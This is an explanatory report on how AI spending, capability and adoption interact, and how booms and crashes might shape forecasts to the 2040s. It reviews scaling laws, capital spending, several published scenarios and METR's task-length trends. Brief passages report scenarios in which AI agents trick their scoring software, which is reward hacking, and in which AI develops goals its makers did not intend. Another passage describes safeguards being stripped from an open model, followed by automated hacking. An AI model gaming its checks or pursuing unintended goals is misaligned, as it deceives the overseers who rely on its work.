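# AI over the next twenty years: forecasts, limits on growth, and the effect of booms and slumps

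## How AI spending, capability and use depend on one another

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing a program, answering a question or finding disease in a photograph. Since about 2020 the best-known systems have been large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then adjust them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Models have improved largely because developers have used more computing power, which is expensive. A handful of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the buildings and chips that provide it.

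People who study AI disagree widely about how capable it will be by the mid-2040s and how much of the world's work it will do by then. They disagree partly about money. Investment booms in railways and the internet ended in crashes, and the shares of AI companies also fell steeply in the autumn of 2026. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of large American companies, mostly in technology, was briefly 20 per cent below its record close of 6 October, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Whether such a crash would delay AI research, the use of AI, both or neither depends on how spending, capability and use affect one another.

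### A capable system can go unused

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is the share of people or organisations that use AI at all. Deployment is the use of AI for regular work, and it depends on both how many people use AI and how much work it does. A clinic that runs an AI program on two patients a month adds as much to adoption as a clinic that runs it on every patient, but it adds less to deployment.

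Eye screening shows how wide the gap can be. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early detection prevents most of the loss of sight. Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, a program that reads photographs of the retina and returns a result without a doctor looking at the image. They enrolled 900 patients at primary-care clinics and compared the program's results with those of a specialist reading centre. The program caught 87.2 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised the program in April 2018 on the basis of this trial.

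Five years later hardly anyone was getting the test. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) summarises a study by Shah and colleagues, who searched the records of 4.96 million diabetes patients at 62 American healthcare organisations for the billing code that covers AI reading of retinal images. They found 3,440 cases since the code came into force in January 2021. The rate barely grew, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. These records are not a sample of the whole population, and the search missed any test that a clinic did not bill. But even if the true count were ten times higher, it would be less than 1 per cent of the patients.

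Adoption looks healthier. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, though those clinics could be using it for very little screening.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates invention (new methods and capabilities) from innovation (products built on them) and diffusion (people taking up the products and adapting to them), and he sees a big gap between models and products. The number of products therefore shows little about how much people use them. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but that total includes devices whether or not anyone uses them.

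Hutton mentions cost, awareness and the difficulty of fitting a new test into a clinic's routine as reasons such systems go unused. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, describes further obstacles for programs that read X-rays and scans. A program's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals other than the one where it was trained. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. Radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, so a program that read every scan perfectly would still leave most of the job undone. The drop in accuracy is a shortfall in capability that did not show up in benchmark scores, but more spending on chips would not directly change insurance terms or how radiologists divide their time.

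### Why equal gains need multiplied spending

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, data and money.

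Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on scaling. They trained language models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and measured each model's loss on text held back from training. Loss is a measure of error: it is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that did come next. It fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, over about eight orders of magnitude. The curve was a power law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes in this general form:

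loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute and A is a constant. The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Everything above the floor is reducible error, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent for compute at about 0.05. Halving the reducible error therefore requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. Multiplying compute by ten removes about 11 per cent of the reducible error, and each further tenfold increase removes about 11 per cent of what remains. At a constant price for compute, a developer that has raised its spending from $10 million to $100 million must spend $1 billion to achieve the next 11 per cent reduction.

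The million-fold figure is an illustration, and it is sensitive to how researchers fit the curve. Kaplan and colleagues fitted theirs without a floor, so a million-fold increase in compute would halve the whole loss. A fit with a floor gives a larger exponent, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving the floor out can easily understate the exponent more than twofold. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists both versions for one set of results from 2022: 0.05 without a floor and 0.154 with one. At 0.154, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute, but this is not equivalent to halving the whole loss, because the reducible part is only a portion of it. In that paper's own experiments, the exponent falls to about 0.032 at large scale, which would raise the compute needed.

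The 0.05 figure also reflects the methods of 2020, and the cost of a given result has changed considerably since. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, against roughly 32 times for hardware. At face value, that gain would reduce the million-fold increase in compute to about 50-fold. But the paper's experiments on small models reproduced only about an eightfold gain. It suggests this is because the most valuable improvements help only when training uses a great deal of compute. If so, a laboratory that runs short of compute also loses part of the benefit of better methods. The 2020 curve does not cover the later stages of training that developers have since added, such as reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to whether its attempts at set tasks succeed.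 Loss is also only an indirect measure of capability, since it measures next-word prediction and few customers pay for that alone.

### From share prices to research and to users

The Week's *The AI bubble* describes the layers of companies through which compute reaches users. Chip designers, above all Nvidia, supply the owners of data centres. These owners include hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave that rent out data centres only for AI. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the data centres to build and run models, which reach users through software. Users' payments pass back through the same layers, and investors make up any shortfall.

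Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. A company can pay for it with cash from its own business, by selling new shares or by borrowing. The lower its share price, the more shares it must sell to raise a given sum. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, and within days the price touched $73.85. A company raising $10 billion must issue about 120 million shares at $83. At $73.85 it must issue about 135 million, and its existing owners keep a smaller part of the firm. Similarly, the yield on a company's existing bonds affects the rate at which it can borrow. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 were yielding almost 18 per cent by 25 November. A new lender would be unlikely to accept much less.

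The cost of capital is the return that investors require on the money they provide. If a planned data centre is expected to earn 12 per cent a year on what it costs, a company will build it if it can raise money at 8 per cent but not if it has to pay 18 per cent.

For years this hardly mattered to the largest builders, because they could pay out of their own cash. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) reports calculations by Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Capital spending took 38 per cent of the five companies' combined operating cash flow in 2020 and, on their own forecasts, will take 113 per cent in 2026. Above 100 per cent, a company must draw on savings or raise money from outside. Alphabet and Microsoft still expected to spend slightly less than their cash flow, while Oracle expected to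 spend more than twice its own.

Lenders and shareholders can lose confidence at different times. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on press reports, shows worldwide AI debt issuance falling from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, before share prices peaked. This is only weak evidence that credit tightened first, because bond sales vary a lot from month to month and the source is second-hand.

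Lower capital spending leads to less new compute, after a delay. Data centres take a long time to build and existing chips keep running, so a cut made this year mainly reduces capacity in later years. Less compute means fewer experiments and smaller training runs, which slows the growth of capability. It also means less capacity for inference, so laboratories may raise prices, limit how much each customer can do or close free services. These effects are offset if many buyers withdraw at once, because existing compute then gets cheaper for those who remain. Use also affects funding, because more use brings more revenue, and a company with more revenue needs less from investors.

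For example, a hypothetical AI laboratory might take in $10 billion a year and spend $25 billion, with $8 billion going to inference for customers, $12 billion to compute for research and training, and $5 billion to staff and everything else. Investors would have to supply the missing $15 billion.

| Annual spending, $ billion | Raises 15 | Raises 5 | Raises nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for customers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
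| Research and training compute | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Staff and other costs | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The laboratory protects inference for as long as it can, because inference earns the $10 billion, so most of the cuts fall on research compute. If the laboratory raises nothing, it stops training, cuts its other costs by well over half and keeps selling its existing model. Charging more would help a little, by passing part of the shortfall on to customers. If the laboratory raises prices by a fifth and loses a tenth of its sales volume, revenue rises to $10.8 billion, inference costs fall to $7.2 billion, and it has $1.6 billion more to spend on research or staff.

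If the laboratory raises $5 billion, it has a sixth of the research compute it had planned. The 2020 exponent implies that a training run with a sixth of the compute ends with only about 9 per cent more reducible error, so the next model would be somewhat worse than planned but could still be better than the last one. The laboratory loses the next multiplication of compute and most of the experiments that might have found a better method. This assumes that it can cut its spending. A laboratory with long contracts for $12 billion of compute a year may go bankrupt instead.

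Real laboratories also depend on outside money. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it listed but has acknowledged that it may still need to borrow, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

### Four things "the bubble bursts" can mean

In a bubble, asset prices are higher than expected future earnings justify. People who predict that the AI bubble will burst may mean any of four events: a price crash (a large, fast fall in share prices), an investment slump (a sustained fall in spending on AI research, chips and data centres), a run of failures among companies that build, finance or sell AI, or a fall in use (people and organisations doing less work with AI than before).

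These four events often happen together, but any one of them can happen without the others. Evidence that shareholders were ruined doesn't show whether construction stopped, and a forecast of lower share prices is not a forecast of less capable AI. Evidence from old booms and current markets is useful only once it is clear which of the events it concerns.

By late November 2026, share prices had fallen steeply but investment had not slumped. TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* reported that Alphabet's shares lost 12 per cent in a single day, in the same week that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon signalled that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips. Analysts still expected those three companies and Meta to spend more than $1.04 trillion in total in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?*. The companies could still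 cancel some of that spending, and Christopher Wood, the strategist at the investment bank Jefferies whose report the NDTV Profit article summarises, thinks the boom may end sooner than those forecasts imply.

Lower investment in AI can benefit some shareholders. On 14 September, amid talk of a slowdown in AI, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3 per cent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that chipmakers depend on sustained capital spending on AI, whereas the companies doing the spending might earn more by cutting it, and that investors had started to price the two groups differently.

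AI technology can survive the failure of companies. If a neocloud goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the data centre, and the new owner can keep running the chips. Croucher (2026) similarly argues in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that AI can thrive even as many of the companies financing it falter. This is more plausible for the use of existing models than for research into new ones, since the invented laboratory relied on investors' money for its research.

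Finally, AI use can lose financial support even when capital is plentiful. Mousa gives the example of earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, began paying for it in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it to read about 74 per cent of the country's mammograms. Large clinical studies then found that clinics with the software carried out more biopsies but did not detect more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018.

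## Written scenarios for the next two decades

A scenario is a written account of how the future might unfold that explains how each event leads to the next. A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as a 30 per cent chance that share prices will halve by 2028. Forecasters are reliable if about 30 per cent of the events to which they give a 30 per cent chance happen, whatever the outcome of any one event. Readers can score a scenario this way only if its authors attach probabilities to it. Most don't, because they want readers to ask how a plan would fare if the story came true.

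In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out a typical method. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the office worked with more than 70 experts and picked five factors that were both important and uncertain. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team discarded those that made no sense, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six factors: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It gives no likelihoods. AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, but this does not imply a 40 per cent chance of a slowdown, because the team wanted variety.

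### A fast scenario and its grades

*AI 2027* is the best-known fast scenario. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It is closer to a forecast than most scenarios because its authors aimed for predictive accuracy. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but their median dates were somewhat later.

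In the story *AI 2027*, progress accelerates because AI does more and more of the research into AI. By early 2026 a fictional company, OpenBrain, improves its algorithms 50 per cent faster with AI than it would without. The pace is three times what it would be without AI by January 2027, and ten times by the middle of that year. By the end of 2027 AI outperforms people at every task and has goals that its makers did not intend. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one with a slowdown.

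Investment grows without a decline until that point. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the leading company has spent $100 billion on a network of data centres by late 2025 and at least doubles the network's size during 2026. The stock market rises 30 per cent in 2026, led by AI companies, with nothing like the fall that actually happened that autumn. The scenario also puts worldwide AI capital expenditure in 2026 at $1 trillion, but it defines this as the cost of owning the compute in operation, so the figure is not comparable with the yearly spending that hyperscalers report.

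In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's finances had mostly kept up with the predictions. Its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, although its valuation reached $500 billion some months late. Capability was further behind on some tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, they had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent.

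The 65 per cent is a rough figure. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute, so the authors averaged by category. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75 per cent. They also measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Progress on this measure was either on pace or a third behind, because the graph they first published contained an error.

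They then used the grade to revise the scenario's dates. The scenario runs 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same progress would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they put the final acceleration between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By November they had changed their minds. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that the AI-driven part of the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi,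 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks this is somewhat less likely than not.

The higher November figure doesn't show an improvement since February, because the February figure averaged many measures and the November one depends on a single quantity at one company. METR also would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. At 1.3, Anthropic would be behind the scenario, which already had a 1.5-fold speed-up in early 2026. The update appeared on 10 November, when AI shares were already falling. If METR is roughly right, research was speeding up as investors lost confidence, at least while laboratories still had the compute they had paid for.

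Another weakness is that almost nothing disrupts AI progress in the scenario. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". A hardware breakthrough might speed progress up, but a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could slow it by far more, so a schedule without shocks is likely to be too early. A loss of funding would be another such shock.

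### Slower routes to a changed economy

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month and took almost the opposite view. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations gain little from a new tool until they rearrange their work around it. They expect change to be slowest where mistakes can kill people. One example they give is a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital with that experience will want long trials of the next program, however good the underlying model is. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which people stay in charge and spend more of their working time directing and checking AI.

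Their argument for slow change doesn't depend on how much investors spend or on a crash. They make few dated claims that can be checked. The flat rate of AI eye screening fits the argument well. The Government Office for Science cites ChatGPT's growth from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. That growth shows adoption rather than deployment, so it isn't the evidence against the argument that it appears to be.

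Both accounts could be right about different workplaces. A laboratory doesn't need permission from insurers or regulators to use AI in its own research, so AI could double the pace of work at Anthropic while clinics hardly change. But if deployment is slow enough to hold revenue down, investors may stop paying for the compute that the fast scenario relies on. That had not happened by early 2026, when revenue was slightly ahead of the fast scenario. Someone involved in the grading later commented on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead.

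In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the economist Anton Korinek (2023) bases his scenarios on whether there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can handle. If there is no limit, workers whose tasks are automated can keep moving to harder ones, and growth continues much as before. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and can do all human work. This happens within 20 years, by about 2043, in his baseline scenario and within five years in a more aggressive one.

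In Korinek's model, wages rise at first in all three scenarios because workers are still scarce. In the two AGI scenarios, wages then collapse as machines become a cheap substitute for people, while output grows much faster. The model assumes an efficient economy, so it has no bubbles or crashes, but Korinek lists limits on capital, such as bottlenecks in chip supply, among the things that could delay AGI after the technology makes it possible. He gives each scenario a probability of more than 10 per cent, which is unusual for this kind of writing but rules out very little. His aggressive scenario runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to tell whether it is right.

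Other writers have chosen dates between Korinek's two. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* puts the rapid acceleration five years later than the AI Futures Project did, and *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* continues to 2040.

### Two British scenarios with a crash in 2028

The Government Office for Science calls its slow scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Both score 1 out of 5 for capability, which is low only relative to the other scenarios. By 2030, AI in both scenarios writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. It still struggles with open-ended tasks, cannot reliably keep skills it learns after release, and occasionally needs people to step in.

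In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limited compute, the shortcomings of current model designs and a shortage of good data on specialised work. Share prices also fall in 2028. Credit tightens, British companies invest less and many start-ups collapse, but the largest technology companies survive. The fall temporarily slows British growth without causing a recession, and by 2030 the market has mostly recovered. Leading developers then put more effort into building products from existing models.

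In Open Frontier, the crash instead starts with open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and modify them. These models become nearly as good as the leading private ones, and businesses switch to them because they are cheaper. The leading developers lose value, which sets off a wider fall in share prices. Separately, conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips and slows the growth of AI capability.

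Slow Burn and Open Frontier have about the same level of AI capability and both include a crash, but Slow Burn scores 1 for adoption and Open Frontier scores 3. In Slow Burn, people and companies hold back because of public opposition, unreliable systems, legal liability and organisations that are slow to adapt, not because of a lack of compute. In Open Frontier, the cheap models that ruin the leading developers' valuations also make AI affordable for everyone else.

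The crash is not the main reason that progress in capability slows in either narrative, though cuts in investment reduce work on AI safety in both. The narratives don't show how much a crash alone would delay better models, because chips, data or model design also fail at about the same time.

The office published these scenarios on 15 June 2026, and AI shares began to fall less than four months later. If that fall is the correction the office described, its date was off by about two years. The scenarios' other main claims concern 2028 to 2030 and remain untested.

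The office's brief outlooks to 2040 cover a wide range of outcomes. After the Slow Burn scenario, the economic effect of AI could stay modest, like that of information technology in the 1990s, or researchers could find a new kind of model and catch institutions unprepared. After the Open Frontier scenario, AI adds steadily to growth through the 2030s. A slowdown before 2030 would therefore not necessarily mean weak AI in 2040.

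### When progress and funding stall together

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios. In the one called Plateau, AI progress slows for both technical and financial reasons. Developers have used nearly all the high-quality text on the internet, so more computing power brings little improvement. They train AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, by using software to score their attempts, but the agents often learn to trick the software instead of doing the task. Meanwhile, a trade war and a likely American recession make investors cautious, and AI does not produce the quick economic gains its promoters promised.

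In this scenario, developers start to find it harder to fund huge data centres in late 2025. The largest models still grow until mid-2026, because companies had already funded and started building the data centres they needed. By late 2026, shortages of data and money together prevent larger training runs. A fictional company then makes one last attempt in early 2027, with five times as much compute as any public model has used.

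In the first ending, the new model is only slightly better. AI shares plunge after the company's chief executive mentions a possible AI winter, a sharp fall in AI funding and interest that lasts for years. Funding rounds collapse, start-ups close or turn to consulting, and only the largest companies are secure. But people keep using AI. Coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each have tens of millions of users, open-source alternatives keep prices low, and doctors start using AI for diagnosis where the law allows it. Investors cautiously return in 2028.

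In the second ending, the gamble works. Shares in the leading chipmaker jump 20 per cent, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, and within months outsiders have removed its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows. Governments ban the open publication of the largest models, and companies sell expensive AI defences to small businesses. The two endings share the same funding drought and training run, but 2028 looks completely different in each because one technical result determines whether the stall lasts.

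Much of what the scenario describes for its first two years has not happened. Large technology companies were planning to spend more in 2026, not less. The steep drop in AI bond sales between June and September 2026 looks more like the funding drought in Plateau, but it came nearly a year later. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that by February 2026 the best models could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic points to acceleration, not a plateau. The scenario was more accurate about the use of AI. In it, coding agents become routine in software teams by mid-2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo quote a statement that Claude Code, one such agent, was already generating revenue at an annual rate of over $500 million in September 2025.

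Share prices also fell for a different reason than in Plateau, where a disappointing model frightens investors. In autumn 2026, investors worried about the rising cost of data centres while models were still improving. The scenario is therefore a better guide to how AI might be used after a crash than to what would cause one.

### A depression that does not stop the research

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) tells the harshest economic story. Yitz, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted it three days after the AI Futures Project published its scenario. It keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics. Yitz did not think this path was the most likely one, and wrote it to show that superhuman AI by the end of the decade is not inevitable. The word "optimistic" is partly a joke, since the story includes a war and an economic collapse.

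In one scenario, a global trade war breaks out in 2025. Shares in OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, fall steeply, its multibillion-dollar purchase of data centres fails, and it can barely afford its next training run. By late 2025 people are talking about a "Second Great Depression", and most AI companies are in serious financial trouble or have closed. OpenBrain still quadruples its compute that year, and AI keeps improving.

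In one scenario, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Replacements will take more than four years to build. By the end of 2026, AI can still do about a day's work before it loses track of the task, and most people agree that AGI has arrived. Chinese researchers train a model that is better than their best human researcher, but thousands of copies of it think too much alike to replace thousands of people, and it only triples the speed of research. By late 2027, progress has become very slow and an AI winter is approaching, while the economy recovers partly because businesses use the AI they already have.

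So the depression ruins many companies, but the loss of chip production is what ends the advance in capability. The price of compute also soars while most AI companies are failing, which fits poorly with the rest of the scenario. That could happen only if the trade war cut supply by more than the slump cut demand.

The first economic prediction that could be checked was wrong. The scenario had most of the industry close to ruin in October 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put OpenAI's valuation that month at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in April. China did not invade Taiwan in the autumn of 2026 either. The technical predictions were more accurate, since a day's work is not far from the 12 hours that METR measured, although METR's figure covers only software tasks and a 50 per cent success rate.

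Kokotajlo replied that a chip shortage preventing AGI by 2027 was plausible, but that the main problem was the ending, and he wanted to know what would happen in 2028 and 2029. Another commenter under the post by Yitz, Vladimir Nesov, described a stall that could happen without a war or a depression. He argued that by 2027 a single system for training models would cost about $100 billion. If AI agents had not become reliable by then, they would not bring in enough revenue to justify much larger systems. Investment would level off even without a crash in share prices, and developers would have to wait for chips to improve.

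### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | How capability develops | Investment and crash | Events up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AI automates AI research and surpasses people by the end of 2027 | Grows throughout 2025 and 2026; no crash | About 65% of pace in 2025; research speed possibly ahead by November 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Keeps improving, but the economy changes over decades | Argument does not depend on it | Few dated claims; slow use in medicine fits |
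| Korinek, December 2023 | AGI in about 20 years (baseline) or five | Efficient economy; no crash | Too early to tell |
| Government Office for Science, Slow Burn, June 2026 | Slows after 2028; little deployment | Crash in 2028, mostly over by 2030 | Shares fell two years earlier |
| Government Office for Science, Open Frontier, June 2026 | Slows after 2028; more deployment | Cheap open models cause a crash in 2028 | Shares fell two years earlier |
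| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau | Stalls by late 2026, then either stays slow or jumps | Funding dries up; crash in 2027 in one ending | Spending and capability both rose |
| Yitz, April 2025 | Near AGI in 2026, then a stall by late 2027 | Crash and depression in 2025 | No depression; no invasion of Taiwan |

A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The broad outcome may be more likely, because other sequences can lead to it. For example, AGI could arrive in 2027 without anything like OpenBrain, and AI could stall without a war over Taiwan.

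Success with one scenario is also limited evidence for the next. Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, praises its accuracy but notes some errors, such as predicting American limits on chip exports to China almost two years later than they happened. That record is a reason to take his later work seriously, but readers are more likely to hear about an old scenario that came true than about the many that didn't.

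The crashes in these scenarios are short. In Plateau, investors return within about a year, and the British market mostly recovers within two years. Yitz stops just as the winter begins. None of the scenarios covers a decade-long funding collapse, so they don't help in judging how much research would survive one.

Most of the stories also end too soon to describe the mid-2040s. The Centre for Future Generations' account stops in 2029, and the British office adds only a few paragraphs on the 2030s and warns that outcomes become much more uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) mention their newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, whose title goes only to 2040. Korinek's baseline reaches 2043, but it is a smooth path in an economic model, with no booms or slumps.

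## Forecasts from experts, prediction markets and economic models

Most people who predict when advanced AI will arrive do so by extending a measured trend. They disagree about which trend to trust, how long it will continue and what an AI system must be able to do to count as AGI.

### The trend in task length

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate programming, though by August they preferred another measure. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. It usually quotes the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

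METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on METR's older set of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. Changing the tasks therefore raised the estimated growth from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold.

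The doubling time makes a difference over several years. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 doublings more. Models would reach that horizon in autumn 2028 if it doubled every 131 days, and in mid-2029 if it doubled every 165 days.

The date also depends on how reliable the model has to be. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time as 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The 50 per cent horizon grew from 4.9 hours to 12 hours between the two models. If the 80 per cent horizon doubles every 131 days from 70 minutes, it reaches a working year only around the end of 2029.

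Even the starting point is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 131 days per doubling, progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take about 15 months. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model properly. It also measures some models late and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

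Equal proportional increases in task length don't bring equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes this easier range may exaggerate how soon AI will be able to do longer tasks.

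In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, and software can't quickly check whether a research direction is good.

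The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this problem affects the whole trend, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He looked at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

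Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published enough detail, but METR found the clearest acceleration there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company. METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, created by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests into one scale so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. The index scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

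That estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. In informal polls and interviews, staff also told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, which is hard to reconcile with a company whose models were improving only twice as fast.

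The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI may be compatible, because index scores can rise quickly on work that software can check while AI improves slowly at messier work. To predict when AI will automate research, a forecaster has to estimate how much of that research is messy.

### Different milestones, different dates

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives April 2026 forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median, the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo changed his forecast partly because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three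 years to one. At four months per doubling, his estimate of the current pace, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

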